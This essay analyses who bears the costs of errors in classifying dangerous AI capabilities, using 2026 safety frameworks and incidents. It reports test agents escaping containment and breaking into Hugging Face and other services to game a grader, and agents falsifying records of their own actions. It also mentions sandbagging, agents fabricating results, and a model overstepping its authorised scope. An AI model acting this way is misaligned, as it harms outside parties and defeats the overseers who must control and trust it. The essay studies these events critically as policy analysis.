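# Who bears the cost of false negatives and false positives in AI capability classification

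## What capability classification is and how it goes wrong

AI capability classification means deciding whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon or attacking a hospital's computers. In most cases, the company that built the model decides this before releasing it to the public. If the company concludes that the model has the ability, it adds safeguards, limits who may use the model, or delays the release. Otherwise, it releases the model on ordinary terms.

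A company can miss a dangerous ability in its model (a false negative) or treat a harmless model as dangerous (a false positive). A false negative mostly harms people who have never dealt with the company. After a false positive, the company loses sales and time, and legitimate users go without help they could have used.

The practice is only a few years old. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their most advanced general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities and use the results in decisions about training, release and security. Companies have since written the idea into safety frameworks, which are published policies that say which capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of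 Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### How a developer classifies a model

Capability classification begins with a threat model, a concrete account of who might do what harm with the model's help, and by which steps. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, compares the path to a harmful act to a ladder with a gate at the top. A state weapons programme already has most of the rungs, while a novice has very few. Evaluators look at which missing rungs the model adds, and they call the difference it makes its uplift. Uplift depends on the person as much as on the model, so an explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone who has no centrifuges.

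Testers then ask the model expert-level questions and give it tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Sometimes they also run trials in which novices attempt a task with the model while a comparison group has only the internet.

A raw score tends to understate what a model can do, so testers also try to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. They give the model tools and scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, run code and try again. They may also train it further on the task or use a version that was never trained to refuse. Since 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has asked for elicitation that matches the effort a potential adversary would make.

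Someone then has to compare this evidence with a written capability threshold, which describes an ability in words and usually gives no test score. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the company judges that the model has reached the threshold, or might have, it designates the model, which means it decides to treat the model as having a dangerous capability. The designation triggers safeguards, such as filters on what the model will answer, checks on who gets access, and tighter security against theft of the model.

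### The written thresholds, and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a rare specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world.

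OpenAI has two levels for each category it tracks. "High" means that a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

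The main term in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the Critical Capability Level. METR quotes the 2025 version as defining this as a level at which models without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Version 3.1 (2026) added an earlier stage, the Tracked Capability Level. According to a newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching this level triggers a proportionate assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

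These definitions rely heavily on words like "significantly", "many" and "heightened". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

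Developers sometimes act before they are sure that a model has reached a capability threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Testing was still under way, and eleven days later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still cited only "preliminary evidence". OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the Critical definition, but being unable to rule it out was enough for the company to tighten isolation and monitoring and to pause internal work on Astra that fell short of the new controls.

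Using "cannot rule out" as a ground for designation reverses the burden of proof, so the safeguards apply until someone makes a good case that the capability is absent. Anthropic added a similar rule to its policy in 2024, requiring an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the thresholds.

"Threshold" has two meanings here. A capability threshold describes an ability, while the decider's threshold is a probability. The decider designates the model if the chance that it has the ability is above that probability. A "cannot rule out" standard sets the probability low, and whether it is too low depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

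### The two errors

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer designates it** | Correct designation | False positive (over-designation) |
| **The developer does not designate it** | False negative (missed capability) | Correct clearance |

Capability classification depends on what it means for a model to "have" a capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that for misuse by people, only the capabilities that people can draw out matter. So a sensible reading is that a model has a dangerous capability if the actors in the threat model could draw that capability out with the effort they would plausibly spend while they have access to the model.

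The table classifies outcomes and doesn't show whether the decision was right. A developer that designates every model with a one-in-five chance of being dangerous will over-designate about four times out of five. That may still be the right policy, just as it is right to evacuate a building when someone smells gas, even though the smell usually turns out to be nothing.

Errors in capability classification are easy to confuse with errors by a request classifier, an automated filter that screens individual requests to a model or the model's answers. Developers often run one after classifying a model. The filter may block a nursing student's question about how a toxin works, or let through a question from someone with bad intentions. Either error can occur even when the developer has classified the model correctly.

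Safeguards and containment can also fail when the classification is correct, as when a user tricks a designated model into helping with a weapon. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is another example. During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. Outsiders suffered the damage, as they would from a missed capability. But OpenAI was already testing for this skill, and CSIS attributes the break-in to warning signs that the company had not properly dealt with during training. However, a developer that underestimates a model may build too weak a barrier around it, in which case the misjudgement contributes to the escape.

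### Four cases that test the definitions

A developer may correctly designate a model as able to help a novice make a pathogen, then apply a filter so broad that it blocks questions about how vaccines work. Users who complain of a false positive are right about their requests, but the model's designation is still correct. The remedy is a narrower filter or an exemption for people the developer has vetted. Anthropic's policy allows such exemptions without changing the designation.

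A precautionary designation is harder to classify as correct or mistaken. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not strongly support the claim that the risk is high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and has applied the safeguards anyway. If better evidence later showed that one of these models gave novices no real help, its designation would count as a false positive, even if it was sensible at the time.

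The written threshold can also be wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of skill at autonomous replication, meaning the ability to copy and sustain itself without people. In 2024 the company decided that this level did not call for those safeguards. A model that met the old threshold would have been correctly designated under the policy's wording but over-designated for the danger it posed. The table judges designations by the danger, since the costs follow from that.

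In the last case, the ability is present but the testers fail to find it. The CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tests, among other things, whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory space can hold. In the first published results, GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, exploited only 5% of them. Barnett and Thiergart recount that when a project called Naptime put new scaffolding around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had cleared the model based on the 5% result would have missed this capability. A clearance can also become outdated, because a model that nobody could turn into a weapon when it was tested may become usable as one months later, even if its parameters don't change.

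### Why neither error is easy to confirm

Suppose a developer designates a model as dangerous and turns on filters, and two years pass without an attack. The filters may have prevented one, or the model may have been harmless all along. The record looks the same either way, because effective filters prevent the attack that would have proved the designation right.

Errors are similarly hard to detect when a model is left undesignated. A year without mass harm could mean that the model lacks the capability, or that it has the capability but nobody has yet used it fully. Attempts at mass harm are rare, and Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail.

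A developer can try to determine how to classify a model's capability by running a laboratory trial with the model's safeguards off. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind in biology, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are released before they end.

One successful demonstration is enough to prove that a developer missed a capability, but no number of failed attempts quite proves that it classified a model as having a capability the model lacks, since the next attempt might succeed. When a developer errs on the side of caution, it and its critics can therefore seldom show whether the caution was necessary.

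### Why the tests do not settle the classification

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that much effort. They add that a model might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

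Tests that fail to elicit a capability can still be informative about misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. If testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, and still fail, it is fairly likely that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the tests of 2024 met this condition. At best, such a failure makes it less likely that the model has the capability, but doesn't rule it out.

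Different tests can also support different conclusions. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, run with models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Both results can be true, since carrying out a protocol takes several steps beyond writing it, and a trial of that size can miss a modest effect. Neither study was designed to establish whether the two results together amount to "significant help". A fixed list of tests would not help much. Anthropic dropped its own in 2024, on the ground that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be "overly conservative".

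Philosophers of science call the general problem inductive risk, the chance of error when someone accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we would need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

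Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main example was work on the toxicity of dioxins, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. They had to classify each borderline slide one way or the other, and each choice risked a different error. Capability testers make similar judgements when they decide how many weeks of elicitation are enough, or whether an exploit that nearly works counts as a success. They make these decisions long before any executive sees a report, and each decision makes one of the two errors a little more likely.

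Rudner's best-known critic, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about the evidence. Whoever is right about science in general, an AI developer must also decide whether to release the model or hold it back. Jeffrey's reply still suggests that testers could estimate how likely the capability is and someone else could decide what probability is enough.

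Who should set the acceptable level of risk is a political question. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list the trade-offs involved, which are how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of mitigation should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set that level. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing must be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits of this kind at AI companies, which in effect make these trade-offs themselves for each model.

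### Producer's risk, consumer's risk and externalities

Factories have long named the two errors after the party that bears the loss. An inspector tests a sample from a batch of light bulbs and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. Producer's risk is the chance that the inspector rejects a good batch, so the factory scraps or retests bulbs it could have sold. Consumer's risk is the chance that the inspector accepts a bad batch, leaving the buyer with defective bulbs.

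Over-designation is like rejecting a good batch, and missing a capability is like accepting a bad one. But the two cases differ in who is harmed. Someone who buys dud bulbs notices, asks for a refund and goes to another supplier, so the factory has its own reasons not to ship bad batches. Most victims of an attack carried out with an AI model's help are not the developer's customers, so they never agreed to the risk and can't take their business elsewhere. In most cases, the developer also inspects its own models.

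Economists call the effect of a decision on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Both errors in capability classification have externalities. The harm from a missed capability falls largely on strangers. An over-designation reduces the developer's revenue, but it also deprives researchers who needed the model and security teams that would have used it to find vulnerabilities before attackers did. A developer that counts only its own losses leaves out part of the harm from each error. Unless it leaves out the same fraction of both, its threshold will differ from the one that would be best for society.

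## Missed capabilities: the costs to third parties and the public

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds no dangerous hacking ability and releases it on ordinary terms. But the tests missed that ability, and a criminal with modest skills uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. On the day of the attack, the developer loses nothing and may not know that its model was involved.

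### Who pays

If a developer misses a model's hacking capability and a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients are harmed first. The hospital postpones their operations, and the criminal may sell their medical records. Patients can see that someone attacked the hospital, but not whether the attacker used a model, or which one. Even a patient who found out would have to show that the attack would have failed without the model's help. Patients can therefore seldom trace their loss to the developer, and they receive no compensation unless a court orders it or the developer offers it.

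When an intruder uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital has to work out what he touched, rebuild its machines and replace its passwords. It has the best chance of tracing the loss because it holds the logs of the attack. But those logs only show what the intruder did on the network, and the developer holds any record of what he asked the model. Someone has to match the two records before the hospital can ask the developer for compensation. If the intruder ran a downloaded copy of the model on his own computer, the developer has no record either.

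Police investigate the attack, and neighbouring hospitals take in the patients. These services rarely bill the developer, so taxpayers bear the cost. The developer pays tax too, but it pays the same amount whether its own model or a rival's helped the attacker, and it may pay none in the country where the attack happened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that AI systems can cause harm outside the country where they were built.

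If the hospital has insurance, the insurer covers part of the repair and recovers the money from all its customers through higher premiums. An insurer has more money and more reason than a single patient to pursue whoever is responsible, but it faces the same gap in the evidence. It may also face many claims at once, since everyone with access to the model gains the missed capability at the same time. Insurance works poorly in that case because it relies on spreading a few losses over many customers. Victims bear any losses above the policy limits, or taxpayers do if the government steps in.

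Other developers lose public trust. Their loss is the easiest to trace, because distrust spreads only after the public has connected the harm to AI. The developer at fault does not compensate its rivals for having to answer questions about a failure they had no part in, though some rivals may gain overall if customers leave that developer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing, not from a model it had wrongly cleared for release. It is still useful evidence of who is harmed when a capability is missed, because the victim must make the same repairs in either case and both companies published detailed accounts.

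The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own, ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 700 agents in the attack and concluded that the agents, which had no criminal behind them, were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would grade their test.

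According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. Its staff worked around the clock. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. It did not report how much this work cost.

Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which let software log in on their behalf, and to check their accounts for recent activity. According to Fortune (2026), the company has 18 million individual customers and 200,000 enterprise customers. If one individual user in a hundred spent ten minutes following this advice, that would total 30,000 hours of work, but each person's loss would be too small for anyone to file a claim.

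Others suffered smaller losses. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. One victim was a customer of Modal, a cloud platform. The agents took over that customer's application and used it in later attacks. JFrog, which makes a software tool that OpenAI used in its tests, had to fix flaws that the agents had discovered. The fixes may have benefited JFrog's other customers, since a criminal could have found the same flaws.

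The only compensation Hugging Face is known to have received was in kind. OpenAI worked with the company on the investigation and admitted it to a trusted access programme that gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked for a full record of what the agents had done, as TechSpot reported, and for $100 million worth of computing power. He wanted the computing power for cyber defence across Hugging Face's user community, so it would have been closer to a public contribution than to compensation for the company's own losses. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared.

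Delangue told CNN that Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people, had neither the resources nor the wish for long court battles with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of the interview. A public-interest law group did sue OpenAI in September, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. A month after the interview, Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. If a company worth that much is reluctant to sue a developer, a hospital or a small business is unlikely to try.

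### How the two companies traced the attack

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose model the attacker had used, or whether that model ran on a developer's hosted service or was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

On 19 July, an OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity in the company's systems. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could then match their evidence.

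This case was easy to trace because the victim had AI tools that could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, and the attack came from the developer's own computers, where the developer kept records. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI. They spent six days at its offices, OpenAI chose the dates they would examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say that, while drafting it, they kept in mind that they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. Both sides behaved reasonably, but an outsider investigating an unwilling developer would have learned far less.

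### A missed capability or a failure of containment?

The break-in was plainly a containment failure, but it is less clear whether OpenAI had also misclassified a model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. The other model, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) described Astra as the first model the company was designating Critical, so OpenAI had not given the research model that label.

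In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought OpenAI's model appeared to meet the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed but saw room for dispute. Part of the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have covered that range. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical.

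The other part of the definition, which covers new kinds of attack carried out from a high-level goal, fits the facts better. OpenAI itself concluded in its technical report that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". But hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries, and the definition leaves unclear whether a group's achievement counts as a single model's capability.

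OpenAI's clearest misjudgement came two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff linked it to agents taking a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By 4 July, the agents had knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The company removed their access, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The decision on 27 June resembles a false negative because staff had evidence of what the agents could do and judged that ordinary precautions were enough, although nobody was deciding whether to release a model.

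OpenAI accepts part of this account. It wrote that its controls had reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that some needed strengthening given what the models had proved able to do. It also blamed training that had reinforced cheating on tasks. Equally skilled agents that kept to their assigned task would have harmed nobody. The evidence supports calling the break-in a containment failure caused partly by underestimating the models, but it does not establish that OpenAI had wrongly judged that a model lacked Critical capability.

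### The three organisations Anthropic disclosed

According to the Russian account of Delangue's interview, Anthropic carried out an internal review after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Anthropic disclosed that, during tests, its own models had also reached the systems of three outside organisations.

These were containment failures, since a model under test should not reach an outsider's systems. They do not show that Anthropic misclassified any of the models, because a developer can know that a model is good at hacking and still fail to contain it.

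Anthropic carried out its review only after another company's failure had become public. Without that review, the three organisations might never have learned whose models had reached them.

Developers have reasons not to search their records for victims, since they would have to pay for the search and would suffer bad publicity if it found any. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents involving the leading companies' agents. Some agents acted against their users' wishes, some escaped from a test, and others made up their results. Many of these incidents may not have harmed anyone outside the companies. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

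### Why the developer has too little reason to prevent the harm

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

When harm is spread thinly across many people, as it was among the Hugging Face users who replaced their tokens, each person loses too little to make a complaint worthwhile. They could in principle act together, but someone would have to organise them and prove what each had lost. Bengio and colleagues classify externalities of this kind as a market failure.

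A delayed harm reaches its victims after the developer has earned its money from the release. By then, the executives who approved the model may have left, and the company may have replaced the model with a newer one. Delay also makes the harm harder to trace, since an attacker who has worked for a year may have used several companies' models.

Tracing a harm takes more than identifying the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is hard to link an injury to a specific design choice, partly because developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility may also be shared among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the person who used it. Even if the hospital obtained the criminal's whole conversation with the model, it would not know whether the developer had tested for that ability properly or had stopped after a week to meet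 a launch date.

These effects compound. A developer that expects outsiders to link it to one attack in ten has reason to count only a tenth of the losses that such a link would bring. If it would then pay for only part of the damage, it has reason to count even less. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, and acknowledge that others might dispute this. The events of 2026 give critics some grounds for doing so.

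### What developers pay anyway

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used AI models to search more than 7 billion logs. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing power, depending on which chips the company used. New security controls added an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. OpenAI also paused some training, shut down the research model that had driven the attack and locked away its parameters.

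These costs are serious for a moderate harm. OpenAI's investigation alone may have cost more than Hugging Face's repairs. Hardly any of this money reached the victims, but such costs can still deter companies, because a developer that expected to pay this much after every such incident would have good reason to build stronger barriers. OpenAI did tighten its controls within weeks.

However, not all of the expense was due to the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct response to Hugging Face, and it was also preparing for Astra's capabilities. More importantly, OpenAI incurred these expenses because its staff had traced the attack to its own agents and the company had said so publicly. In the hospital case, nobody may ever connect the attack with the model, which would leave the developer with nothing to investigate and no reputational damage to repair. For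 a moderate harm, the developer's own losses can therefore match or exceed the victims' if someone traces the harm to its model, but will be close to zero if nobody does.

Reputational damage is also an imprecise penalty. When distrust spreads across an industry, the company at fault suffers only part of the damage, and more careful companies suffer the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI and other leading developers were facing more scrutiny after models escaped their test environments. It is difficult to say how much of that scrutiny was distrust spreading from one company to others. Anthropic had breaches of its own to disclose, so it was responsible for at least some of the scrutiny it faced.

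Catastrophic harms are easier to trace because they are more likely to be fully investigated. But the developer's losses stop growing long before the public's do. An attack that killed thousands of people might destroy the company through lost customers and public anger, and a pandemic that killed a million could do no more to it. Once the company is ruined, its share of the total loss shrinks as the harm grows.

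The people who run AI companies may care about those deaths regardless of the financial consequences, and a pandemic would also threaten them and their families. These motives can make a developer more careful than financial incentives alone would. But the motives vary among executives, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much they affect decisions when a release is due.

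## What a designation costs the developer, and what it can earn

If the developer in the hospital example had found its model's hacking ability and designated the model before release, its costs would have started immediately, while the hospital would have paid nothing. The developer could have roughly estimated much of its own cost, but not the harm it had prevented.

### The parts of the cost

Some of these costs end when the model goes on sale, and others last as long as the model does.

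| Cost | How long the developer pays |
|---|---|
| Delayed sales | Until release |
| Sales that the restrictions rule out | As long as the restrictions last |
| Customers who leave | Until they come back, if they do |
| Security work | Mostly once, with upkeep afterwards |
| Computing power for filters and monitoring | Whenever the model runs |
| Slower research | During the pause, though later models may also arrive late |
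| Staff moved from products | Until they return |

A delay can postpone sales without losing them. A model that would have been the company's best product for six months loses nearly a quarter of that time if it goes on sale six weeks late and its successor arrives on schedule. If the successor is also six weeks late, the model gets its full six months, but the company is now six weeks behind schedule. The harm to the company from falling behind depends mostly on whether customers can switch to a rival in the meantime.

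Restricting a model costs the developer more after release than before. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expect developers who restrict models already on the market to face financial, reputational and legal risks, partly because customers may by then depend on what the model can do. They suggest writing the right to restrict a model into contracts and arranging alternatives for customers in advance. Their options range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down, so the cost of a designation depends heavily on which response the developer chooses.

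Monitoring is the clearest recurring cost. The 20% overhead from OpenAI's new controls applies to inference, the computing used to run models, including during parts of their training. At that rate, monitoring $100 million of computing would cost about another $20 million, although OpenAI says the share varies a lot between tasks. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, so false alarms can also delay research.

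The cost of security work is harder to attribute to a designation, because a developer needs much of it anyway. Before OpenAI resumed some of its training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reported that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company would need many of these repairs to protect its models from theft, even if none of the models could help build a weapon.

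Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company gives up whatever those people would have built instead, a loss that doesn't appear in any accounts. Slower research is just as hard to price and may be the largest loss, since developers now use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic has begun keeping significantly stronger new models out of that work for 14 days, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days.

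### The pauses and restrictions of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and kept it off general sale because of its skill at finding security weaknesses. Only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software, could use it. LLM Stats counted 12 partners and 40 other vetted organisations, and noted that Anthropic's written policy did not require the restriction. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that about two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general sale. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

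Podcast host Rob Wiblin gave the boldest estimate of what the restriction cost. He thought selling Mythos would probably push Anthropic's annual revenue rate into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he does not explain where the number comes from. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) cites one source who put the rate above $65 billion at the end of July. That is well short of Wiblin's figure but doesn't refute it, since Fable 5 was the restricted version and had been on sale for only about seven weeks.

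OpenAI delayed its Astra model more briefly. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said that day that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. On 1 September, OpenAI designated the model Critical and said it would at first open the advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers. The rollout began two days later. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a separate product, GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November. The restriction may therefore have postponed some sales to security teams without ending them.

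OpenAI also paused training twice. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by earning rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety concerns. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the second pause began in September and ended on 1 October. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" after the first pause and later described the suspension of its most capable models' training as a competitive cost. It gave no dollar figure in either statement.

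In September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that safety requirements slow its releases and that it had held this model back.

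Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported at the end of August that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

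Only some of these costs come from designating a model. The limits on Mythos and on Astra's cyber features clearly do. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the cost of its August pause came from the Hugging Face break-in and how much from Astra. The September pause followed a containment failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly overstepped its instructions, a behavioural fault that could occur in a model with no dangerous ability. Anthropic's six-week delay came before there was a model to classify, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it. These cases help show what a delay costs, but adding them all together would greatly exaggerate the cost of designation.

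### Why revenue does not reveal the cost

OpenAI's revenue grew quickly through these months. In mid-August, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) reported an annual revenue run rate of more than $40 billion. At the end of September, Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Between the two reports, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, restricted some of its features and paused training for the second time.

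Astra itself went on sale in those weeks, and customers were paying for a model much stronger than the last one, so the designation may still have cost the developer money. Developers mostly designate their most capable models, which are also the ones customers most want. Designation and rising revenue will therefore tend to appear together even if each designation costs a great deal.

Timing causes a second problem. A training pause in August doesn't affect August's sales, which come from models the company has already finished. The company loses sales months later, when the next model is late or weaker than it would have been. By then, prices, rivals' releases and the number of customers have also changed. The two revenue figures may also use different definitions, and both would have to be reliable before anyone could conclude much from the gap between them.

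To measure the designation's effect on revenue, an analyst would need to know what OpenAI would have earned from Astra without it, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitute would be a comparison of two similar products from one company, one restricted and one not, or internal sales forecasts from before and after the decision. Developers have the forecasts but little reason to publish them.

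Share prices react faster, but they aren't much easier to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have been responding to something else, since the shares had been trading for only eleven days. The rise is evidence against the idea that investors treat any delay as a disaster, but it doesn't show that they would welcome a longer delay or one that took a finished product off the market.

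### What a designation can earn

A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell also implies that the model is very good. Newspapers cover the announcement, and customers whose work doesn't involve the dangerous capability learn that a much stronger model is coming. Both effects require only that people believe the model is dangerous.

A restricted model can also command a high price. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6 according to LLM Stats. But it also promised $100 million in usage credits to cover part of their use. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than that, since it only had to supply the computing. Anthropic later charged vetted users less for a newer model, which *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists at $8 and $40, about a third of the original prices.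 Exclusive access probably softened the loss from a narrow release, but dozens of organisations are a small market compared with the general public.

Goodwill with governments is harder to measure. OpenAI gave the White House early notice about Astra, and officials who get such a warning may trust the company more later. But a developer can't control which officials believe its warning, and those who do may act on it. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic had to wait for government approval to restore access.

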